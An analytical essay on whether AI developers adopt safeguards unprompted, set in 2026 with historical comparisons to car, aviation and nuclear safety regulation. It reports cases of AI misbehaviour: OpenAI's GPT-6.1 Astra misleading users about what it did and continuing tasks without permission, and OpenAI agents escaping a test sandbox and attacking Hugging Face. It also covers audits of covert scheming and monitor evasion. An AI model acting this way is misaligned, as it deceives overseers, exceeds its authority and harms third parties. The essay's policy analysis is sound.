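A dispute with the Pentagon offers better evidence about motives. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused to let the US military use its model without restrictions, and lost the contract. The institute's index also describes how hard such limits are to check. When journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

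OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners. The US government had requested this limited release so that it could assess the model, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI adopted its most expensive safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, it said that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Many training runs and tests of its Astra models had to wait until staff could move them into more secure environments, and staff moved safety research first.

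In September, OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration, and by November 18 it had begun to use them. Staff can no longer go ahead merely because nobody has found a problem, which reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI relies less on isolation once a model has finished training. Employees who use a finished model may connect it to the internet, their Slack messages and the company's code. According to OpenAI, the model's own alignment then matters more, as do monitors that look for leaked data and attempts to get around security.

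OpenAI has held back at least one model under its stricter approach. GPT-6.1 Astra was due within about a month of GPT-6 Astra, but in tests it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of these findings and praises OpenAI for being open about them.

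Sam Altman said the decision was made in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. This is almost exactly what sceptics predict, and it also limits what we can learn from the decision about other dangers. Customers soon notice when an assistant lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release this model.

OpenAI has also given outside evaluators access, though less than Altman promised. In September he pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the pledge, because each evaluator gets only the access OpenAI decides its assessment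 needs.

Under Apollo's agreement, for example, six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work secretly against the company, and whether its monitors would detect such behaviour. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may report the refusal. Even with these limits, outsiders will see far more than a company's published documents contain.

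### Promises with conditions

Companies have safety frameworks that set out in advance what they will do about dangerous models. OpenAI adopted its first one in December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the framework as limiting a model's development or release according to how risky the model is.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with a High capability could worsen existing risks of severe harm, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a Critical capability could create new risks of severe harm, so it needs those safeguards during development as well.

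The 2025 update also added an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to do four things:

1. Confirm rigorously that the risks have changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. Conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

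*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) interpreted the change as a sign of competitive pressure to release models quickly, and noted that OpenAI had already been accused of lowering its safety standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* recounts reports from around the same time that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

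The four conditions make the exception narrower than the headline suggests, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The third condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add only a little to the total risk. A third company could then make the same argument, and each company might be right about its own contribution while the total risk kept growing.

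The update also narrowed the framework. OpenAI limited it to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It moved persuasion to other rules and listed "undermining safeguards" as a subject for further research because that danger did not yet meet the criteria. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. In 2026, the company published a second framework to match legal requirements in California and Europe. That framework covers harmful manipulation.

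OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the company's leaders the final decision on safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. The people who can overrule the safety experts are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework. Some companies made a pause depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers thought "moving the goalposts" in this way had undermined safety frameworks across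 the industry.

A promise to pause matters most when a company would rather carry on, so dropping it as the company's models become more dangerous removes the protection when people need it. But a company that weakens its promise may still pause. OpenAI twice paused some of its training within three months of the institute's criticism, without waiting for its rivals.

### Grading the companies

The institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of AI developers. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from tests of dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Staff collected evidence up to June 3 from public sources and a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall scores below run from 0 to 4.3:

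| Company | Overall | Score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
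| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for controlling very powerful AI, its internal monitoring, and the safety research it does or supports. Six of the nine companies failed in this category. Companies did much better at sharing information and dealing with current harms than at preparing for the catastrophe that safety advocates fear. Converted back into numbers, the average grades are about 1.6 for sharing information, 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety.

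Companies also differ widely. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. They urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks. The sceptics' prediction therefore fits Anthropic far better than xAI, although both employ very capable engineers.

Readers have good reasons not to treat the grades as precise measurements. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when he released the index that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Stuart Russell was one of the seven reviewers. The index grades companies partly on whether they answered the institute's questionnaire and on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks by disagreeing with the institute. The reviewers chose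 their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. Reviewers therefore had less information about those four companies, and may have mistaken some unanswered questions for neglect of safety. Mistral, which develops open models, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach.

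Published policies can also make a company look better than it is. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company ran a broad set of tests. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests. In its index, the institute did identify a related weakness and advised OpenAI to assess a model's risks before employees used it widely, rather than afterwards. OpenAI had adopted such a rule by November.

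### Models that anyone can download

Most of the safeguards described so far work only while the developer controls the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives up that control.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's computers | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users can try to trick the model | Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing |
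| Classifiers | The developer checks every request | Users can leave the classifiers out |
| Monitoring | The developer can detect misuse and close accounts | The developer doesn't see how people use the model |
| Withdrawal | The developer can replace the model within days | Existing copies keep working |

A developer of open models therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. It can test what people could do with the model after removing the safeguards, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to publish the weights. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that in 2025 Altman postponed an OpenAI open-weight model for a second time to allow more safety tests, because the company could not take it back once it was out.

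Mistral has a point when it objects to a common standard. Developers of open models cannot run Fable 5's classifiers on other people's computers, so it would make little sense to mark them down for not doing so. But Mistral can still test its models for dangerous abilities and publish a policy on when it would withhold a model. Both are more important because it publishes its weights.

Open models also limit what careful developers of closed ones can achieve. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit. It comes from Moonshot, a Chinese lab known for its open models. A classifier on Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model may only delay misuse by that long. The delay is still useful if defenders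 repair their software in that time, which is the aim of Project Glasswing.

### Which safeguards companies supply

Companies have been quickest to fix faults that spoil the product for users, who soon complain if such faults are neglected. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days of release, although many users had liked it at first, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could encounter its faults.

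Companies have been less dependable about safeguards that customers can't see, such as how well they isolate their research models, who may overrule their safety experts, and whether they would really pause at a danger threshold. OpenAI already monitored many of its agents but not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and four of the leading developers weakened their promises to pause. OpenAI greatly improved its isolation and monitoring after July, but only because of a break-in at another company.

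Commercial pressure doesn't explain every safeguard. Anthropic held Mythos back before any disaster had happened and made Fable 5 less convenient for paying customers. These are the sceptics' best examples, because both decisions mainly benefited people who might otherwise have become victims of an attack. But both came from the company with the highest grade in the index, so they are weak evidence of what xAI or DeepSeek would do with a similar model.

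The record is also too short to establish that failures are rare. Suppose companies had released 20 dangerous models, each with every necessary safeguard. If the chance of leaving one out were 14 percent per release, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of that record. They would need about 300 releases without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. The calculation also assumes that later models are no harder to make safe than earlier ones, which few people on either side believe.

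Governments therefore can't simply wait for a longer record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to severe harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI left out a safeguard it needed. That single failure is enough to disprove the claim that no competent developer would do so. Sceptics can still defend the weaker claim that competent developers usually include the safeguards they need and add missing ones after an accident. What Anthropic and OpenAI have done largely fits this weaker claim, but no company has yet had to correct a failure on the scale that advocates fear.

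## What made earlier technologies safe, and whether it applies to AI

Both sides argue from cars and aircraft. LeCun argued that no carmaker would be stupid enough to leave out brakes, and Pinker expected engineers to make AI safe as they had other machines. The historical record partly supports them, but manufacturers did not make cars and aircraft safe by themselves.

### Did accident deaths fall by 95 percent?

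Pinker wrote that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by "more than 95 (and often 99) percent" from their highs in the first half of the 20th century. American statistics roughly support him for work, and for driving if one counts deaths per mile:

| American death rate | Early figure | 2023 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At work, per 100,000 workers | 61 (1913) | 3.5 | 94% |
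| On the road, per 100 million vehicle miles | 24 (1921) | 1.26 | 95% |
| On the road, per 100,000 people | 29 (1937) | 12 | almost 60% |

Deaths per person have fallen less than deaths per mile because Americans drive much more than they used to. They drove about 60 times as many miles in 2023 as in 1921, and annual road deaths rose from about 13,000 to about 41,000. The same could happen with AI. If each use became 95 percent less likely to cause harm while use grew a thousandfold, total harm would rise fiftyfold.

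Airlines did better. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell about 97 percent, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The claim is too strong for accidents at home. Pinker's essay cites *Enlightenment Now* for the figure, but the book gives declines over the 20th century of 92 percent for deaths by fire, 90 percent for drowning and 59 percent for falls. These categories also leave out accidental drug overdoses, which have risen sharply.

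So the improvement is real and very large, even if the 95 percent figure is not right for everything. Pinker credited governments as well as engineers, writing that they had used accident statistics to introduce "countless regulations, devices, and design changes".

### Seat belts and the law of 1966

Some carmakers offered seat belts before any law required them. Ford sold lap belts and padded dashboards as options on its 1956 models, but Chevrolet outsold it that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Volvo began fitting the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let its rivals use the patent for free. American manufacturers didn't make even simple lap belts standard in front seats until their 1964 models, after Wisconsin and other states had begun to require them.

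In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused the car industry of putting style and cost ahead of safety. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a Senate hearing. The scandal helped the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act pass Congress, with a House vote of 371 to none. The Act let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, and from 1968 those standards required shoulder belts in the outer front seats. In the same year, a federal appeals court ruled against General Motors, holding that manufacturers must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash, even if no defect in the car caused it.

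Most drivers still did not wear their belts. The government tried to force them with a device that kept 1974 models from starting until the people in front had buckled up, but drivers hated it and Congress banned the requirement within months. Only about 14 percent of Americans wore belts in 1983. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them, and about 90 percent of Americans now do.

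Carmakers supported laws requiring people to wear seat belts partly to avoid having to install airbags or automatic belts. The federal government had offered to drop its plan to require those devices if enough states passed seat belt laws. In 1983, the Supreme Court had written that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. Congress eventually required airbags in all new cars anyway.

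The death rate per mile fell at least as fast before the federal government began regulating car design under the 1966 Act as it did afterwards. It fell by 77 percent between 1921 and 1966, and by another 77 percent over the longer period from 1966 to 2023. Sceptics can fairly cite this, but some of the early fall came from better roads, traffic lights and driving licences, which governments provided.

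The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new standards had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks. But the death rate had stopped falling by the 1960s and was rising in the years before the Act. The federal road safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The agency was judging its own work, but few researchers now doubt that seat belts save lives.

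OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have also drawn on this history, comparing AI safeguards to better roads and the enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Governments and drivers bore most of the burden of those measures. The comparison leaves out the 1966 Act, which put obligations on manufacturers.

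### How aviation learned from crashes

Aviation companies asked for regulation much earlier. In the 1920s, manufacturers and airlines wanted the federal government to license pilots and inspect aircraft, because a frightened public would not buy tickets. Congress agreed in 1926. A crash by one airline put passengers off all of them, so careful companies had a commercial interest in making their competitors follow safety rules.

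The industry also learned from its failures. In 1954, two British Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air. Investigators put the body of another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens when an airliner climbs and lands. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights it burst, because repeated stress had cracked the metal. Capable engineers at one of the world's leading companies had missed the fault. Rival manufacturers learned from this and designed stronger aircraft, which is the iterative engineering that LeCun has in mind.

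Accident investigators work separately from the people who assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board finds the cause of a crash, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Companies and pilots therefore have less reason to hide what happened.

The aviation industry found that it could learn as much from near misses as from crashes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a hill after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had almost made the same mistake. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The government then set up a confidential system, run by NASA, that lets pilots report mistakes, usually without being penalised.

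### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even this system failed in 2018. Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus and wanted to sell an updated 737 quickly. It also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the new one without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed that training.

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had to approve the design, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

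In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led the software to push a Lion Air flight into the sea, killing 189 people. The regulator's analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The regulator still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

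Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, and American regulators let the 737 MAX fly again after 20 months. Congress also tightened the rules for approving new aircraft.

Boeing had decades of experience, strict regulators and tens of billions of dollars to lose, and it still shipped an aircraft without an adequate safeguard. The cause was close to what the race models predict, since a rival's lead had made delay expensive. Sceptics can point out that the fault did not spread, that engineers corrected it and that flying remained extremely safe. But regulators grounded the aircraft only after a second crash, even though the first had revealed the danger.

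### Do societies usually regulate too much?

Some AI optimists instead conclude from history that the public will react strongly to a new technology even if nobody campaigns for safeguards, and that governments usually end up regulating too heavily. If they are right, advocates who call for early rules make the overregulation worse. Pinker, who generally welcomes safety regulation, has mocked some of it as "ludicrously risk-averse", citing the ban on using a mobile phone near a petrol pump.

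Nuclear power is the most serious example. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that nuclear electricity causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including those from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents, compared with about 25 for coal, which kills mainly through air pollution. Yet after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which caused no detectable harm to public health, American regulators tightened their rules and did not approve a new reactor until 2012. Coal supplied much of the electricity that new reactors would have generated.

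Caution also led to deaths in Japan, according to the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity prices rose. The economists estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that more people died from the resulting cold than from the accident.

Regulation was one reason American nuclear power stalled, but demand for electricity had also slowed before 1979, interest rates were high, and builders managed many projects badly. The rules that made nuclear power expensive may also be partly responsible for its good safety record.

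Coal is a problem for the general claim, because governments tolerated its pollution for decades while they were restricting reactors. They also let companies sell leaded petrol from the 1920s, despite doctors' warnings that lead was poisonous. The last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. People react much more strongly to sudden, frightening accidents than to slow harm spread over millions of people. AI could cause either kind of harm, so governments might regulate some of its dangers too much and others too little.

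Too much caution could still do serious harm. If AI speeds up medical research, a rule that delays it will lead to deaths that better treatments would have prevented, and nobody will be able to identify the people who died. Safety advocates answer that a delay is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 could accept that and still oppose a long delay.

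### Would an AI company have to report a near miss?

Aviation's improvement depended on people finding out about each other's failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require something similar of AI developers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

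- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and does not happen in a test designed to bring it out

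KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in injured nobody, fell far short of a catastrophe and happened during a safety test. It was much worse than a near miss by aviation's standards, because the agents damaged another company's security.

According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. KQED reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry resistance. According to the California State Assembly, several business groups opposed the bill or demanded changes, but Anthropic supported it.

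Companies will learn little even from the incidents their rivals must report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. By contrast, an aircraft designer can read exactly how the 737 MAX's software failed. OpenAI and METR published long accounts of the break-in, but OpenAI did so voluntarily.

In September 2026, Newsom asked California agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked for recommendations on outside evaluators and on an emergency "kill switch", which had been part of an AI safety bill he vetoed in 2024. He had changed his mind within two years, after incidents that did limited damage.

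### What a company can lose

Lawsuits encourage manufacturers to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. This works less well when the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected loss to society is 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion. A safeguard that removes the risk for $20 billion is therefore worth buying for society. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. Its expected loss is 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion, so it saves $15 billion on average by declining the safeguard.

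In general, if p is the probability of the harm, H its size, W the most the company can lose and c the cost of the safeguard, society wants the safeguard when p × H > c. The company buys it only when

p × min(H, W) > c.

Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. Anthropic's finances give an idea of how large W might be. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion.

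| Most the company can lose | Its expected loss | Buys the $20 billion safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $131.8 billion (Anthropic's cash and short-term investments) | $1.3 billion | No |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | No |
| $1.5 trillion (Anthropic's market value) | $15 billion | No |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | Yes |

A company would need at least $2 trillion at stake before the safeguard paid for itself, so even one that stood to lose all of Anthropic's market value would decline to adopt it. The calculation also assumes that victims always win in court. If they had only an even chance, the company's expected payments would halve.

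Liability still has some effect, because the $500 billion company would pay for any safeguard that removed the risk for less than $5 billion. Executives may also care about the victims, their reputations and their own lives, which the formula leaves out. But the sceptics' business argument was meant to show that companies would buy safeguards without needing a conscience, so it doesn't cover a company that buys the expensive one out of conscience or fear of death.

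Insurance can reduce ordinary risks, since an insurer that has to pay for accidents will demand precautions or charge more. But AI companies have trouble buying enough cover. By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly secured only about $300 million of cover for AI risks (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

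Nuclear power had the same problem. In 1957 private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident, so Congress capped the industry's liability and later made reactor owners pay into a shared fund, now roughly $16 billion. Because the cap limited what owners could owe in damages, most of the pressure for safety had to come from inspectors who could refuse a licence.

### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

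New York and Illinois have followed California in passing AI laws. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
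| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audits | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Although these are state laws, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard because developers operate in all three states.

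The 1966 Act let officials set safety standards for cars. The AI laws mostly make each company write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, and California's SB 53 also forbids false statements about them. But SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring an independent auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. But the auditor checks whether the company has met its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. California passed laws in September 2026 that set standards for AI auditors but don't require companies to have an audit. A company that chooses to have one may reduce its liability, according to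 Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Only the state's attorney general can seek the Illinois fines, and victims can't sue under the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A fine of this size would hardly affect the decision about a $20 billion safeguard, though a public finding that a company had broken its word might drive customers away.

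In July 2026, the European Union postponed the detailed duties that its AI Act puts on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. The duties will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay does not affect the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Those rules began to apply in August 2025.

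The federal government has mostly resisted regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. By contrast, the states' seat belt laws of the early 1960s led to stronger federal rules for cars.

### Campaigners and courts

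The nearest parallel to Nader's campaign is the effort to protect children who use chatbots. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, and his mother campaigned for a new law. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to assess risks and, in certain cases, to warn parents when a child threatens self-harm. *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

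This took much less time than the campaign for seat belts. But the harm had identifiable victims, and parents understood it at once. A campaign against a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to speak for it, so it has to rely on forecasts or on company leaders' own statements.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies on November 12, 2026, citing warnings by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. They want a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to bar further development of the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes their complaint that no other industry has the right "to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". That is broadly true of aircraft and reactors today, but American carmakers largely set their own safety standards until 1966.

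California's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, concerns an event that has already happened, the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, making the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has investigated the break-in openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

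Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack* reports that Bonta compared AI to ordinary products, saying that people must not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy." He agrees with LeCun about what a competent company should do, but accuses one of the world's leading AI companies of not doing it.

Neither case had produced a ruling by early December. Courts have more experience punishing past harm than preventing a disaster that experts disagree about, so California's suit looks easier to win than the nonprofits'. Large settlements can change an industry. In August 2026 a social media company agreed to pay 47 states and other governments up to $17.1 billion and to change its platform to protect young users, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. By then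 the harm had been accumulating for years.

### Correction or compulsion?

A sceptic can argue that all this shows the system working. California passed SB 53 before any AI catastrophe, whereas more than a million Americans died on the roads before Congress passed the 1966 Act. When the Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in the law, the governor set out to fix it within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that companies would be careful without outside pressure, and LeCun listed laws and penalties among the things that make companies behave. On this view, lawsuits and auditors are an ordinary part of making technology safe, and are among the safeguards sceptics expect to appear.

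An advocate can use the same events to argue that companies needed pressure to adopt safeguards. Industry groups fought SB 53 until it no longer covered the kind of incident that happened six months after it took effect. Newsom wanted a kill switch only after the accidents that advocates had warned about. If safeguards depend on rules and lawsuits, "nobody would build it without them" is true only where people, including advocates, have done the political work.

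The two accounts are compatible, since outside pressure has usually helped to correct problems. They differ over what LeCun's question implies people should do. If sceptics tell the public to relax because companies will be careful, they may weaken the pressure that makes companies careful. Advocates who demand strict rules for every danger, however, may repeat what happened to nuclear power.

Carmakers, regulators and courts had decades to make cars safer, which matters more than which of them deserves the credit. No single crash could kill more than a few dozen people in the meantime. On Christiano's forecast, an AI takeover could come before the first compulsory audits in Illinois begin in January 2028. If AI develops more slowly than he expects, legislators will have time to strengthen the laws after several more failures, as they did with cars.

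## Why the two sides keep repeating the exchange

When LeCun and Amodei disagreed about the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, they repeated much of the 2019 debate between LeCun and Russell. Readers discussing the 2019 debate on LessWrong suggested several reasons the argument recurs. Researchers have since interviewed and surveyed AI experts, and have had people who were worried and unworried about AI argue for weeks to see whether they would agree.

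### What readers made of the 2019 debate

One commenter blamed the division of labour, which lets people overlook the difficulty of work they don't do themselves. Someone starting a newspaper may think of the articles as "just journalism" that they can pay someone to write, while the journalist has to deal with details the owner never sees. Similarly, an AI researcher may think of safeguards as a component that somebody will add, while a safety researcher may talk about autonomous superintelligence as if building it were the easy part. The commenter conceded that if everyone thinks their own job is hard, safety researchers will call safeguards hard whether or not they are, so outsiders learn little from hearing it.

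Another commenter argued that cause and effect run the other way. People who think safety is easy have no reason to spend a career on it, so the field attracts people who already think it is hard. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think safety is very hard, and that 50 of them go into safety research along with 10 of the other 900. Then 83 percent of the safety researchers will think the problem is very hard, compared with about 5 percent of the other researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

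Others pointed to differences in how LeCun and Russell do science. LeCun likes to try things, fix problems as they come up and work out the theory afterwards. Russell wants a theory he trusts before a system becomes dangerous. LeCun has good reason for his preference. In an earlier argument with the researcher Ali Rahimi, he complained that a similar demand for theory had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. One commenter feared that LeCun would draw the wrong lesson from this success, because the best way to make AI more capable may not be the best way to make it safe. If a safeguard on a powerful system fails, the harm could be much greater than the time a researcher usually loses to a failed experiment.

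Two people can also expect the same future and describe it differently. Fires rarely destroy whole cities today because cities have fire brigades and building codes. A resident can fairly call such fires a minor danger, while the fire chief treats them as a serious one. At the 2023 Munk Debate, LeCun took a position like the resident's. He argued that AI posed no existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or permanent ruin, because people would solve the problem. His opponents answered that people had to acknowledge the risk to solve it. LeCun was judging the risk on the assumption that people would build the safeguards he expected, and his opponents were judging it without that assumption.

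### The Munk Debate vote

At the Munk Debate on June 22, 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67 percent of the audience supported the motion beforehand and that 92 percent said they could change their minds. Afterwards, 64 percent supported it. Munk Debates (2023), the organiser, announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions.

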